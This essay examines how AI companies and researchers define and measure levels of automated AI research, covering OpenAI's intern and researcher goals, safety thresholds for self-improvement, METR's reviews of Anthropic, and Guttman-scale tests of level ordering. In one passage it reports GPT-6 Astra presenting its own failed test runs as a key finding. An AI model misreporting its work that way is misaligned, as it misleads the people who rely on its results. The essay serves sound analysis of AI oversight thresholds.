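In the October figures, the success rate falls from 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks, a drop of about a quarter when task length doubles. If each further doubling had the same effect, agents would succeed alone at about 20% of tasks that take a person two to four working days. The same calculation with the March figures gives 4%. Both are rough guesses, and the true rates could be quite different, because success may fall faster on longer tasks, and researchers may delegate only the long tasks that suit agents unusually well.

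OpenAI's definition doesn't include a success rate, so it's unclear whether 20% is enough. If "can carry out" means that the system has sometimes completed such a task, a handful of successes would qualify, and OpenAI very likely has them. But if it means that a researcher can hand over a three-day task and expect the system to finish it, the published evidence suggests that OpenAI hasn't reached this level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts the figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

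OpenAI can fairly reply that it never claimed the intern would work alone. Its definition specifies human direction, and human interns also get stuck and ask for help. Measuring success without help is therefore a harder test than the definition requires. An agent that completes a three-day task after two corrections from its supervisor has arguably done what people expect of an intern.

The amount of human help affects how long a task the AI has really done. Suppose a researcher has a project that would take her three days. She divides it into twelve steps of about two hours, gives them to an agent one at a time and corrects the plan after each. The project succeeds, and someone reading the records might count it as a task of a few days. But the agent only worked on two-hour tasks, and the researcher did the planning that connected them. OpenAI reports whether a task needed one or more interventions,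 but a quick clarification and a complete change of plan both count as interventions. To support the claim about longer tasks, OpenAI would need to show how much of the planning people did.

Evidence from OpenAI's staff supports the claim in a looser sense. The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors* reports that in July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6, an earlier model than Astra, over a human research intern for most tasks. For the November report, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

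These answers suggest that the agents are very valuable to the people who use them. They don't show that the agents can do tasks lasting several days, because a tool that saved ten minutes on each of thirty small jobs a day would be just as hard to give up. The trade was also hypothetical, so nobody had to work without 40% of their colleagues.

If the standard is instead the significant acceleration of researchers' work described in Pachocki's October 2025 roadmap, OpenAI would need evidence about speed. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test experimental tools in one day instead of several. For research as a whole, OpenAI offers a capabilities index, which combines benchmark results into one score. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since late 2024. But the two versions use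 different benchmarks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do better on its own version, so the 2.4-point difference could easily come from the choice of tests.

OpenAI also wrote the definition, collected the data, graded the tasks and announced the result. It was fairly open about the weaknesses of this process. In September it called its measurements preliminary, acknowledged that they did not cover all use of agents and warned that the link between the amount of code and research progress was uncertain. In November it called the picture "still partial". These cautions are sensible, but they are in tension with OpenAI's unqualified announcement that it had reached the goal.

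The published evidence indicates that OpenAI has a system that can do many research tasks of up to a day, often with help. OpenAI may well have met its own definition, but outsiders cannot confirm this for tasks of a few days. OpenAI could make the claim much easier to check by publishing a random sample of these multi-day tasks, with the original request, every human correction and the final result, and asking outside researchers to grade them.

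### What the March 2028 goal leaves open

OpenAI has defined the second level less fully than the first:

| | Research intern | Automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Target date | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| Kind of work | well-defined research tasks | larger research projects, to advance deep learning and alignment |
| Length of work | includes tasks of a few days | no figure |
| Human role | direction | supervision, of an unspecified amount |
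| Required success rate | none given | none given |
| Required quality of results | none given | none given |

Accounts of the human role differ. TechRadar described the goal in 2025 as a fully autonomous researcher, and Kahn explains it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. In September, OpenAI more modestly described the researcher as working "under human supervision". Pachocki has written that the hard part of automating AI research is doing it "in a way that keeps people a part of" the process. In November, OpenAI said that its reporting did not mean it intended to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

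A system could therefore meet one version of the goal and fail another. For example, an AI in March 2028 might spend six weeks improving a training method, with a person choosing the problem and approving each major experiment and the AI doing everything else. It would satisfy OpenAI's September wording, but it would not be fully autonomous or have set its own question. None of the published wordings rules out an improvement too small for anyone to use.

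Six weeks is an invented figure, because OpenAI hasn't said how long a "larger" project is. If the company sets the length only after it sees what its systems can do in early 2028, its forecast will be almost impossible to get wrong, even though it gives a precise date.

### Who supplied the ideas behind Astra

Whether the automated researcher has to choose its own questions matters a lot, because people still supply most of the ideas at OpenAI. For the November report, the company asked researchers where the key ideas behind September's GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls OpenAI's "new frontier model", came out on the same day as the report.

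For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central, though AI models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models, according to Infobae.

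This is a notable change within a few months, though the evidence is a few people's recollections of their own work. After a long conversation, researchers may remember an idea as their own when the agent suggested half of it, or credit Codex with something they would soon have tried themselves. OpenAI could check the recollections against its conversation logs to find out at least who mentioned an idea first.

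Most of OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing what to work on. Some complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that people have to review closely before running it at a larger scale. In September, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote, so staff were rarely asking them to do it. One pretraining researcher believed he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, but he had no confidence that this would last.

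If he is right, a system could start choosing good research questions well before March 2028, and it might do so while still failing at many longer engineering tasks. OpenAI's two levels do not cover that case, because their order is based on the assumption that a system learns to complete well-defined tasks before it takes on open-ended projects.

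## Levels defined by how much AI speeds up research

On some scales, a system reaches a level when it speeds up research by a stated amount, however closely people supervise it. OpenAI's definition of a research intern doesn't require a speedup, so a system could meet it without making anyone's work faster.

AI companies use levels like these as safety thresholds, at which they plan to take particular precautions. They worry that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has worked out how to control them.

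### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, now in its second version, has two levels for AI self-improvement:

- A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.
- A model reaches Critical in either of two ways. One is to be a superhuman research scientist. The other is to cause a generational improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months.

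OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. These development safeguards are important for self-improvement because a model can speed up its developer's research without being released.

OpenAI first applied this version of the framework in 2025, to its models o3 and o4-mini. It reported that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, had found both models below the High level for self-improvement. That finding came well before GPT-6 Astra and the heavy use of agents that OpenAI reported in 2026.

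The second route to Critical is a fivefold speed-up. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement in four weeks, which implies that one would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that nobody could measure this speed-up. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, say how to compare one release with another or specify how many months count as "several". The critique proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation.

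Two months is more than 300 hours of skilled work, and METR's tasks only go up to around 16 hours, so evaluators could not apply this rule yet either. The rule would also replace a level based on effect with one based on capability. A system could handle two-month tasks and still speed up research only slightly if the company had no spare processors to run its experiments.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes two levels for machine-learning research, one based on speedup and one on automation. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The first level has no numerical threshold, so two evaluators could agree that progress was 1.5 times as fast but disagree about whether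 that was substantial.

### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic's test is the most detailed of the three. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of improvement across its models, and it has several conditions:

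- Anthropic observes, or expects, two years' worth of progress in one year.
- It measures this against the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also against the fastest extended progress it has seen without them.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to such things as more staff or computing power.
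- If the trend continued, even greater acceleration would be likely.

The policy says that this means doubling the pace of progress, which is different from doubling researchers' productivity. Staff may become far more than twice as productive before progress doubles.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an update to the company's policy threshold for AI research among the changes since the February report. A change like this can have good reasons, such as a clearer definition, but it makes findings harder to compare from one report to the next.

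### How close Anthropic is to a doubling

In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than a factor of 2. METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed 2.

METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. This is within 0.03 of the threshold, which is too close to settle whether the models had crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR therefore considers it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already done so, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers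 at both organisations lean towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

METR's larger assessment, published at the same time, looked at the trend up to October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, they estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

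METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

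The estimate also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had estimated a factor of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that there were three recent unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. An outsider who plotted only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

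METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also reasoned that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but don't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind that guess.

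A new kind of model can steepen the trend in AI capabilities even if people did all the research behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The 80% figure also affects whether Anthropic meets its own test. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. Without AI, progress would be 1.9 − 0.72 = 1.18 times as fast as before, so AI has multiplied the present pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. By this calculation, Anthropic is very close to doubling its past pace but further from doubling the pace it would have today without AI. The policy mentions both kinds of comparison, so whether Anthropic meets the test depends on how it estimates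 the pace without AI.

The past pace is uncertain too. METR points out that progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and models may have improved more on these than on messier work.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic updated its position several times in filings with the American securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares in the autumn of 2026. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once, and by then it was also saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

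The determination rests on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

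Counting expectations is reasonable because a benchmark score measures research that is already finished, so a company that waited for the trend to double would take its precautions late. But outsiders can't check an expectation against data. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when, and METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of redactions.

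Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who read the published November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and also thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to monitor AI development much more closely at this level. It would record all critical activity and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

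### Levels by labour speed-up

Outside the companies, researchers have proposed effect levels for a different purpose, to make sure that people who argue about powerful AI mean the same thing by it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research bases his levels on the labour speed-up. An AI system multiplies labour by Y if it is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees work Y times faster. His levels include:

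- A "3x AI" is as useful as tripling the speed of every employee.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task that people can do remotely, works at least twice as fast and costs no more than five times as much.
- A very generally superhuman AI is much more capable than people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The multiplier is measured against the AI systems that were publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt also assumes that the company spends as much on running AI as it does on salaries, and that it has had a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit the AI into its work. Without these conditions, the same system could count as a 3x AI at a company that used it heavily and a 1.5x AI at one that had just bought it.

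Greenblatt chose labour over progress because progress also depends on things outside the AI system, such as computing power. If two companies had the same AI but one had far more processors, their progress would differ while Greenblatt's level would be the same for both. This makes the levels useful for discussing what a system can do, but anyone who wants to know how soon the next model will arrive still has to convert labour into progress.

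The second level was harder to define than it looked. An engineer at a chip factory may know things about its machines that no AI could know without working there. If such jobs count, AI could be better than people at nearly everything important long before it reached the level. Greenblatt now excludes this kind of narrow experience.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by the job that AI could take over. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* began with a "superhuman coder", and its later forecasting model uses this sequence:

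- An automated coder could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.
- A superhuman AI researcher could do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is better than the company's best researcher by twice the margin that separates the best from the median.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
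- An artificial superintelligence surpasses the best people at those tasks by twice the margin that separates them from the median professional.

These levels are defined by capability, and the forecasters separately estimate how much each would speed up research. *AI 2027* estimated a speed-up of about 5x for the superhuman coder and 25x for the superhuman AI researcher. If the first estimate is wrong, a company could have its automated coder and find that research had only doubled in speed. Greenblatt's definition rules out this kind of mismatch, because a system that only doubled the output of labour would be a 2x AI. The uncertainty is instead about what a 3x AI will be able to do.

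### What happens if the humans leave

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, asks how much output would fall if people stopped working. She defines three milestones:

- AI reaches adequacy when it can produce something without any people, however little.
- It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output.

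She applies each milestone to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones in all. AI production includes chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants.

An invented company shows how the milestones work. Its output with both people and AI is always 100:

| Output without people | Output without AI | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | none |
| 5 | 40 | adequacy |
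| 50 | 20 | parity |
| 110 | 10 | supremacy |

In the second row, the company would lose 95% of its output without people and 60% without AI. The losses add up to more than 100% because people and AI make each other more productive. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people because tractors don't farm by themselves.

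AI could therefore produce a very large speed-up without reaching adequacy, Cotra's first milestone. Farm machinery has multiplied a farmer's output many times over without reaching it. Similarly, a company could pass Anthropic's doubling test, and perhaps even OpenAI's fivefold one, while its research would still stop without its human staff.

Cotra earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She now places this somewhat beyond parity. At parity, people might still be better at many important subtasks, so losing them would reduce output. In the table's third row, losing them would halve it.

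In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that if AI agents replaced all the staff, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing poor code might advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to test this, because a company that handed its research to barely adequate AI would lose nearly all its output.

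### Measuring against a company without AI

Levels defined by how much AI speeds up research are closer to what people want to know than levels of capability or autonomy, but they are much harder to measure. A benchmark needs only one AI system and one set of tasks, whereas measuring a speed-up also requires a comparison with work done without AI, which a company that uses AI everywhere can't observe.

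A randomised trial is the most direct substitute. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced software developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably out of date. The finding that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect is still relevant to every survey.

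METR tried to run a new trial but could not get reliable results. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that many developers had come to depend on AI so heavily that they would not work without it, even in a control group. Control groups therefore become harder to recruit as AI becomes more useful.

### Asking the staff

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests of autonomy, so the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff.

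METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes problems with nearly every stage of this process. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as people who put it at 49%, so even 16 identical answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

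The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. According to the introduction, Anthropic would use the survey to rule a higher safety level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people nevertheless chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent them direct messages to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard. But Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so any mistakes it corrected were likely to be ones that overstated the risk. METR also found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

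METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also suggested tracking spending on the different inputs to research, as well as algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power.

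Larger surveys still depend on people's ability to judge their own speed, which is in doubt. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

Other groups gave lower estimates. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

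The factor of about 12 from Anthropic's Slack polls in October was roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. METR's estimate of the progress speed-up over the same period was only about 2. The two numbers measure different things, so the polls could be far too high, or roughly right about labour while other bottlenecks hold progress back.

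### Counting code

Code output can be measured without relying on people's memories or guesses. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated how much research speeds up when researchers produce eight times as much code. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and applied several standard economic models of how coding combines with other work. In all of them, the researchers' total output more than doubled.

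In a simple version of the calculation, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of all other inputs, such as planning and interpreting results. If the amount of code rises by a factor of 8 and the other inputs stay the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The answer depends heavily on the model. Suppose instead that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that researchers used to spend half their time on each. As a commenter on Kwa's post pointed out, even instant coding would then at most double the number of projects, so researchers would need only twice as much code. If they wrote eight times as much code, most of it would be going into something other than finished research.

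As an example of how that could happen, the same discussion describes one person's team that could now test more product ideas in code but found good ones about as often as before. Anthropic has also said its staff use Claude to build exploratory tools and make long-postponed repairs that they would otherwise have skipped. That work has some value, but presumably less per line than the code they considered essential in 2024. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion.

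### The mid-career engineer

OpenAI's report of 18 November 2026 includes a survey question that closely resembles the company's definition of its High level. OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they would rather have its newest internal model or a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Infobae reports that 27 preferred the newest model.

The High level requires an impact equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, relative to 2024. The survey had researchers choose between the new model and nearly the same thing, an engineer plus the AI of 2024. Researchers who prefer the new model value it at least as much as the engineer. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the model meets the condition for 27 of the 28 researchers.

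The survey question doesn't exactly match OpenAI's level. The level specifies a "highly performant" engineer, and respondents may have imagined an average one. The level also applies to every researcher at OpenAI, but even with a random sample of 28, this result would be compatible with about one researcher in six preferring the engineer. People who answer a survey about AI may also be unusually keen on it.

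More importantly, the survey measured researchers' preferences, while the framework is about impact. Researchers might prefer a model because it is available at any hour, doesn't need managing and has no views of its own on what the team should do, even if a good engineer would contribute more to the next model. People also tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as METR found in its trial, and anyone who does would overvalue the model here too.

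The comparison leaves out cost, but so does the High level. In October the average researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. That could pay for a mid-career engineer in many places, so the agents could plausibly now be worth about as much as one.

The survey makes it hard to be confident that OpenAI's newest model is far below High, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached that level. OpenAI could test the condition more directly by giving some teams an extra engineer and the agents of 2024, giving others the newest agents, and comparing what they achieved after three months. It would be difficult to recruit researchers for the first group, since 27 out of 28 said they would choose the newest agents.

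## Whether systems reach the levels in order

OpenAI puts its level for innovators above its level for agents, which suggests that AI will handle long assignments before it invents things. If that order holds, agents' success at long assignments should give people some warning before AI starts to invent. If systems can skip a level, there may be no such warning.

### Guttman's cumulative scale

Social scientists have a standard test for this kind of order, which the sociologist Louis Guttman developed in the 1940s. On a perfect Guttman scale, anyone who passes one item also passes every easier item, so you can tell which items a person passed from how many they passed. School arithmetic comes close to a perfect scale, since a child who can do long division can almost always subtract.

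To apply the test to AI, a researcher would check every system against the condition for every level, instead of stopping at the first failure. Here is an invented result for four systems:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| X | yes | yes | **no** | yes | no |
| Y | yes | **no** | yes | no | no |
| Z | **no** | yes | no | no | no |

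The three entries in bold are out of order, because in each case the system fails a level but passes a higher one. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the share of entries that are out of order, or 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* gives 0.90 as the usual minimum, so these levels fall just short.

The same article warns that researchers count errors in different ways. Some statistical packages use the number of levels a system passes to predict which ones it passes. System X passes three levels, so the prediction is Levels 1, 2 and 3. It actually passes Levels 1, 2 and 4, which makes two errors, at Levels 3 and 4. Systems Y and Z also have two errors each, so the coefficient falls to 1 − 6/20 = 0.70.

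A high coefficient can also be misleading. Adding three levels that no system reaches leaves the first method's error count at three but increases the number of entries to 32, which raises the coefficient to 0.91. AI scales often have top levels that no system has reached, so they could pass the test partly for this reason.

To correct for this, researchers compare the coefficient with the share of entries they would get right by guessing the more common answer for each level. In the invented table, that guess is right for 14 of the 20 entries, or 0.70. Using the order of the levels therefore achieves half of the possible improvement over guessing, (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.5. If the researcher counts six errors, the coefficient falls to 0.70 and there is no improvement. CSUN's *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis* gives a case with ten people, five questions and five errors. Its coefficient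 is 0.90 and guessing gives 0.60, so the order achieves three-quarters of the possible improvement.

Even if systems have reached a scale's levels in order so far, they may have done so for historical reasons. If every company built chatbots before agents because customers wanted them in that order, the table would show no exceptions until one company built agents first.

On some AI scales, systems reach the levels in order by definition. A system at the 99th percentile on a task is also at the 90th, and an AI that can lead a task can presumably do parts of it under close direction. So on a single task, a system can't reach DeepMind's performance levels or Epoch AI's automation levels out of order. Systems can reach levels out of order when a level covers many tasks, or when each level describes a different kind of ability, as OpenAI's do.

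### OpenAI's success rates by type of task

OpenAI's November 2026 report has the most detailed figures on how unevenly agents perform in AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains that the breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October and counts only tasks that agents completed without human help. These rates come from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

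| Type of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users | 25% |

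Communication, analysis and infrastructure are broad categories that may include some of the narrower ones.

Agents are more than twice as successful at monitoring a training run as at launching one. An engineer who can keep a run healthy can usually start one too, so a level based on human skill might have grouped the two tasks. Monitoring probably suits agents because it mostly involves reading logs and noticing changes, whereas a launch can fail over one wrong setting. The monitoring tasks may also have been shorter, and OpenAI would need to compare tasks of equal length to rule that out.

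Tasks can have a consistent order even when success rates are uneven. If every model did best at monitoring and worst at serving code, the tasks would form a good Guttman scale, and OpenAI could predict which type of work its next model would master. The order fails only if different models master the tasks in different sequences. OpenAI's published averages combine many agents, so they don't reveal whether this happens. The company could find out by giving each of its models from the past year the same tasks of every type.

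The spread of agents through OpenAI's research also gives little sign that systems reach the levels in order. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into Epoch AI's six phases. Agent use grew across these phases between January and August, although high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). People did not have to wait for agents to fully automate one phase before using them in the next.

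### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI's Automation Reports, published in October 2026, test whether AI can do the jobs of Epoch's own staff. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI would look for in an employee's work, and a model's score is the share of items it satisfies. Epoch AI would be willing to automate a task if a model scored 100%. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or asked for revisions on every task.

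The models did better on clearly defined work and worse where they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples:

- **Coding and data analysis** were among their stronger areas.
- **Planning research** went well at first, because the models could suggest promising directions, but they struggled to turn these into experiments that someone could carry out.
- **Running a pilot experiment** exposed a serious error by GPT-6 Astra. It gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.
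- **Designing a graphic** was difficult even with many examples of Epoch AI's style. Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into its chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues caution that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have satisfied the easier items. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, for example, could satisfy many items about clear code and tidy presentation, and its main conclusion would still be wrong.

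These results can't show whether AI masters the tasks in order. If a pass requires 100%, all 66 combinations of model and task appear to be failures. A table of 66 failures has no errors and a perfect coefficient of 1, but guessing "fail" every time would predict it equally well. Epoch AI had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but a test of order needs tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail.

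A high general ranking is not enough to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and none met the standard.

### Inventing before finishing a day's work

In mathematics, AI may have reached OpenAI's Level 4 before completing Level 3. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. OpenAI has since released hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts. Yet without help, its agents complete only 35% of research tasks that take four to eight hours. Google's agents don't seem more reliable. Naam estimates from Google's data that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes.

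Whether this breaks the order depends on how one reads the two levels, since OpenAI has published only short descriptions of them:

| | Level 4 requires inventions in at least one field | Level 4 requires inventions in many fields |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 3 requires the ability to take actions** | both reached, in order | Level 3 reached, Level 4 not shown |
| **Level 3 requires reliable work over several days** | Level 4 reached first | neither shown |

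The lower left reading seems most natural. A user who hands over several days of work presumably wants to rely on the result, and a proof of an open problem is a good example of a mathematical invention. If the proofs hold up, AI has reached Level 4 in mathematics without completing Level 3.

This would be an error in Guttman's sense only if the same system did both, and the unnamed model that wrote the manuscripts may differ from the agents OpenAI's researchers use every day. Someone would have to give the mathematics model a set of day-long engineering tasks to be sure.

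A system can qualify as an innovator at a much lower success rate than it needs to qualify as an agent, because people tend to judge innovators by their best results and agents by their usual results. It could therefore reach the levels out of order even if it were equally good at both kinds of work. Suppose a system solves 5% of the open problems it attempts and completes 5% of its week-long assignments. A mathematician who gives it 100 problems and can check the proofs will get about five new theorems, and may well call it an innovator. A manager who gives it 100 assignments will get about 95 failures and stop using it.

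### Levels that allow exceptions

OpenAI could reply that a level is a summary, so a few exceptions don't matter. Guttman's test allows errors in up to a tenth of the entries, and DeepMind assigns a general level based on most tasks. On this view, AI that proves theorems but can't finish a day's work is still below Level 3, with an unusual strength in mathematics.

This is reasonable for describing a system to someone who wants help with ordinary office work, but it is less useful for predicting discoveries, because the discoveries may be the exceptions. A forecaster who expected new theorems only after agents became reliable would have predicted the 2026 results too late.

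Another possible defence of the order is that the levels overlap. AI might invent things before it handles long assignments reliably, but still become a reliable agent before it becomes a reliable inventor. Researchers could test this by recording the dates of first success and reliable success for each level. If the order holds for the dates of reliable success, it would give warning of routine invention by AI, but not of the first important inventions.

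### A profile of nine scales

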